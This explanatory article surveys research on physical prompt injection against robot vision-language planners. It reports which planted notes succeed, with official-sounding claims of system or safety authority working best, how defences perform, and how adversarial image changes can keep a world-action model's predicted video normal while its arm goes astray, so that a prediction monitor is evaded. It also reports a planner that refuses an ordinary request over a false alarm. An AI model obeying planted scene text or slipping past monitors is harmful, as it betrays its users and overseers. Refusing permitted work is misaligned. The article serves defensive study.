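A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. When it works as a robot's planner, it receives a camera image and a person's command and writes a plan that other software turns into movement. An attacker can target the model by placing text in the camera's view, which researchers call physical prompt injection.

In August 2026, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested it on a sorting task. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each model received a photograph and a command that it could fulfil only by putting a fruit in the blue basket. It replied with an item, a basket, a list of steps and a short explanation. The researchers used 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, with three table layouts,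 three versions of the command, three models and ten repetitions:

21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials.

An attack succeeded if the model chose what the note called for, which happened in 27.0% of attack trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused a mistake. The arm never moved, so these figures measure bad plans, not physical accidents.

The type of note made a large difference. The table shows averages over the three commands, calculated from the paper's results.

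| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general label, such as one marking a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A different sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| A claim to come from the system, an operator or a safety rule | 72% | 70% | 11% |
| A contradiction of the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |

Notes giving a different sorting rule worked only when the command contained a sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule in the command gives the note something to overwrite, so a more detailed command is not always safer.

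In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The researchers therefore treat the success rate as how often a model mentions the note multiplied by how often it then obeys. This gives 35.1% × 76.7%, or about 27%, for GPT-4o and 24.2% × 20.7%, or 5%, for Qwen. They conclude that Qwen both attends to notes less and defers to them less. However, the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket. A model that had already picked the wrong basket might mention the note to justify its choice, so the explanations are weak evidence about how it decided.

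All three models were old by the time of the study. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices, including the newer Gemini 3 Flash, and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulated surroundings. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the attacks worked over 80% of the time, even when distance and lighting varied and motion blurred the image. These studies used different tasks and texts from the sorting study, so their rates cannot be compared with its rates.

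### Three ways to ignore a note

Samarakoon and colleagues then repeated the attacks with three simple mitigations. The first added a warning to the prompt to ignore any instructions in the scene. The second called the same model again with the image, the command and the proposed plan, and had it correct the plan if it did not follow the command. The third used software to find text in the image and cover it with a plain colour.

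| Mitigation | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | The robot may ignore useful signs |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | An extra model call for each plan |
| Covering text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The robot cannot read anything in the scene |

None of the mitigations made the models worse at sorting when the note was harmless, but sorting plastic fruit doesn't require reading. The researchers warn that the mitigations could interfere with tasks that depend on reading shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels, though they did not measure this. They also used the same 20 notes throughout and tried no adaptive attacks.

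Even with the warning, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time when the command included the sorting rule. One note said the blue basket was out of service, and the other said not to use it. The study counts obeying these notes as a failure because an attacker wrote them, but in a real warehouse, a worker might put up the same notice because the basket is broken.

### Trust boundary confusion

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues named this problem *trust boundary confusion*. The term describes a robot's inability to decide whether to follow writing in the scene or its user's request when the two conflict. In software security, a trust boundary separates input that a program can rely on from input that it can't. A robot's camera delivers both kinds in the same image, with nothing to show who put up a sign.

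The confusion can cause two opposite errors. A robot *fails open* when it follows misleading writing, and *fails closed* when it ignores a sign it should have obeyed. A "turn right" sign could lead a car around a roadblock, point to a car park or, if an attacker put it there, send the car off a cliff. The wording is the same each time, so the robot has to judge the sign from its surroundings.

Chang and colleagues demonstrated both errors on a small robotic arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one test, the user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. The planner ignored the warning and ordered the move. In the other, a nearby artwork contained a phrase about stopping and looking around, and the planner raised a false alarm and refused an ordinary request. These are single demonstrations, but because the same model made both errors,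 making it generally more or less willing to follow signs would correct one and worsen the other.

A larger test used an image-editing assistant, also running on GPT-4o. Helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to edit the picture, and misleading text asked for something the user had not requested. The table gives results for plain text added to the corner of the picture.

| Defence | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
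|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 55.9% |
| A filter that removes any instruction or warning | 0% | 0% |
| Chang and colleagues' three steps | 1.1% | 99.0% |

The filter's zero in the middle column would look perfect in a test that included only attacks.

The researchers' own defence calls a model three times:

1. **Observe.** The first call lists all the writing and symbols in the image.
2. **Judge.** The second compares them with the user's request and with safety rules for that kind of work, and decides whether they are helpful or misleading.
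3. **Plan.** The third follows the writing if the judge accepted it, and otherwise follows the user.

With this defence, the arm's planner warned the user about the paint and ignored the artwork. Across seven models and both kinds of task, the assistants followed misleading text 2.5% of the time on average, and most followed helpful text over 95% of the time. The weakest model, DeepSeek-VL-7B, did so only 38% of the time in one comparison. The defence's three calls also take longer than one, which could matter in a moving car.

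The judge has no better evidence than the planner about who wrote a sign. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit official-sounding wording, which the most successful type of note in the sorting study used. If the judge wrongly accepts a sign, the planner stops following the user's request altogether.

A sign is easier for the defence to reject when it contradicts something visible. In a simulated drone landing, the researchers marked a rooftop where people were standing with a notice that it was safe to land. The unprotected model chose that roof, while the defended model compared the notice with the people in the image and chose another. A robot that can predict the results of its actions might also check signs against those predictions.

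### How world-action models work

Robotics researchers use several similar names for models that predict or act. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, distinguish three. A *world model* predicts what a robot will observe if it takes a given action, but does not choose the action. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, without predicting their results. A *world-action model* links the choice of movements to a prediction of what the robot will see. In its full form, it produces both:

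(*o*, *l*) → (*ô*₁, …, *ô*_H and *a*₁, …, *a*_H).

Here *o* is what the robot observes now, *l* is the instruction, *a*₁ to *a*_H are the next *H* actions, and *ô*₁ to *ô*_H are the observations the model expects as the robot takes those actions. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, the output might be two seconds of arm movements and a short video of the cup rising.

Zhang and colleagues describe four ways to couple prediction with action:

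| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine, then act | One model generates a video of the task, and another works out movements that would produce it | Mistakes in the video carry over into the movements |
| Use the video model's features | The action model reads the video model's internal features, without waiting for a finished video | People cannot easily inspect the plan |
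| Generate both together | A single model produces the video and the movements | Training needs recordings of robot actions, which are much scarcer than ordinary video |
| Predict only in training | The model learns to predict video, but the robot runs without that part | The robot has no explicit picture of the future to follow |

Only the first and third designs normally give a monitor a predicted video to examine. The fourth is attractive because generating video is slow. According to *Physical AI* (2026), results from a model called Fast-WAM suggest that prediction during training may be enough, although the evidence from real robots is limited.

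A prediction is useful while the robot is moving because most robots carry out actions in batches, called chunks. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, explain that a chunk typically lasts half a second to two seconds, and that the model takes in nothing new while the robot executes it. If someone bumps the table, the motors keep pushing towards positions set before the bump. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that a model's errors grow the further ahead it predicts, so longer chunks are riskier. People can correct a movement sooner, partly because the brain uses an efference copy to predict what the movement should feel like.

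### Comparing the imagined future with the real one

*When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) gives a world-action model a similar check. The model plans up to 64 actions and predicts the images that should accompany them. As the robot moves, a small verifier receives the latest camera image, the predicted images, the remaining actions and the instruction. It outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the rest of the plan is to work. The robot continues if the score is at least 0.5 and otherwise makes a new plan.

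A change in the background can alter many pixels without affecting the task, while a cup that has shifted slightly in the gripper may ruin it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the verifier to do more than measure how different the two images look, using segments of successful and failed runs, along with successful ones they had deliberately corrupted. Each check takes 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for an alternative that reruns the whole model.

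They tested it on a two-armed robot doing six tasks, such as pouring from a bowl, clearing a table and stacking blocks.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, new plan every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84 seconds |
| New model, fixed plans of 64 actions | 61.7% | 39 seconds |
| New model with the verifier | 75.0% | 41 seconds |

The bottom two rows use the same world-action model, so comparing them isolates the verifier's contribution. The verifier raised the success rate by 13 percentage points and added only two seconds. The percentages are consistent with 20 attempts at each task, which would mean 90 successes in 120 with the verifier and 74 without it. The gain is substantial, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

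In simulation, the whole system completed 88.2% of runs across 50 tasks, compared with 85.7% for the earlier model. Most of this gain came from the new model, which reached 87.4% without the verifier. On the five hardest tasks, removing the predicted images from the verifier's input lowered success from 76.4% to 71.6%, so the images helped somewhat. The verifier still made many mistakes. Matching runs that kept going without it failed 78% of the time when it had recommended a new plan and 32% of the time when it had recommended continuing.

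Detecting a failure does not ensure that the robot can correct it. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a later verifier that separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.992. When the verifier raised an alarm, a second model wrote a short instruction to guide the robot back to the predicted state. This raised the task success rate only from 97.85% to 98.10% on one simulated benchmark and from 72.60% to 72.98% on a harder one, where more than a quarter of runs had failed without it.

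They also found that their world-action model largely ignored its instruction. With the camera image held fixed, an empty instruction produced almost the same attention pattern as the real one. A model like this may predict what usually happens in such a scene, whatever the user asked for, so a robot doing the wrong task could still match the prediction perfectly.

### A plausible prediction with the wrong action

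Some researchers hope that a monitor could inspect a robot's predicted future before it moves and reject anything dangerous. This would work only if the robot's actions matched its predictions. Two studies tested this safety check by making small changes to simulated camera images to try to cause a mismatch. Neither study planted any instructions, so neither is a case of prompt injection, which the first explicitly excludes from its scope.

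*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, July 2026) tested an attack that changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. On a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks, one model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%. That model outputs only actions, so it had no predicted future to inspect. The researchers then attacked two models with visible predictions while trying to keep those predictions close to normal. Success fell from 98.1% to 63.0% on one and from 98.4% to 67.0% on the other.

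Random noise of the same strength caused drops about three quarters as large, to 71.0% and 75.2% for the two models, so most of the damage is not specific to the attack. Among attacks with similar effects, trying to preserve the prediction reduced its average shift only from 14.01 to 13.04 on the paper's scale. Li and colleagues show that these models are fragile, but give only modest evidence that the prediction can stay normal while the action goes wrong.

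The evidence from November is stronger. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked eight world-action models in simulation with changes about half as large. Success rates fell from 87–100% to 0–11%. At this lower strength, BadWAM was little more effective than random noise.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the prediction would reveal the attack. They ran one model from 200 starting positions and compared its predicted images with what the simulated arm did. When the attack was also designed to keep the prediction normal, the arm ended up 13.3 centimetres from its proper position on average, but the prediction showed only 14% of the visible change. When it wasn't, the arm was 27.4 centimetres off and the prediction showed 61%. Hiding the attack roughly halved the displacement, but the robot still failed almost every task.

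This can happen partly because the part of the model that chooses actions can read the current camera image directly, as well as the predicted future. When Dai and colleagues restored the undisturbed information about the current image, 99% of the hidden attack's effect disappeared. Restoring the predicted future removed only 12%, so the disturbance had mostly reached the actions without passing through the prediction. In two of the five models whose actions depend on a predicted future, however, most of the effect still passed through it.

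A monitor that looks only at the predicted video could therefore approve a movement that goes wrong. A check during the movement, like the one by Wang and colleagues, uses more evidence, since an arm 13 centimetres out of place should not match the prediction. But this check relies on camera images that the attacker has altered. Sensors in the arm's joints could measure its position separately.

### What prediction can catch

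Suppose Ana asks her kitchen robot to put the shopping away, but a visitor has left a note on the counter telling robots to throw out the medicine. The robot obeys the note. It predicts an image of the bottle in its gripper and then one of the bottle in the bin. The camera images match, so the prediction error is close to zero. If the bottle had slipped to the floor instead, the error would have been large, even though Ana would have kept her medicine.

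| Event | Does the prediction match what happens? | Would a check on prediction error help? |
|---|---|---|
| A cup slips from the gripper | No | Yes, the robot can stop and make a new plan |
| Someone moves the box the robot is reaching for | No | Yes, if it checks before the chunk ends |
| An altered camera image sends the arm off course | Not once the arm moves | Perhaps, if it has a sensor the attacker hasn't altered |
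| A note makes the robot put fruit in the wrong basket | Yes | No, the robot did what it planned |

Prediction could help with the last case in a different way, by showing the result of a plan before the robot carries it out. If Ana asks the robot to put an apple in the blue basket and the predicted image shows it in the red one, software could detect the conflict before the arm moves. This resembles the sorting study's second check, which let through 4.1% of attacks on GPT-4o. The approach needs a specific request, because if Ana tells the robot to put everything where the labels indicate, either basket could be right.

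Predicting results might also help a robot judge some signs. A robot with a good enough model could predict that wet paint would smear its gripper, which would give it its own reason to heed the warning. But the blue basket looks and behaves the same whether or not a notice reserving it is genuine, so the robot would need to know who put up the notice and whether that person had the right to reserve the basket.
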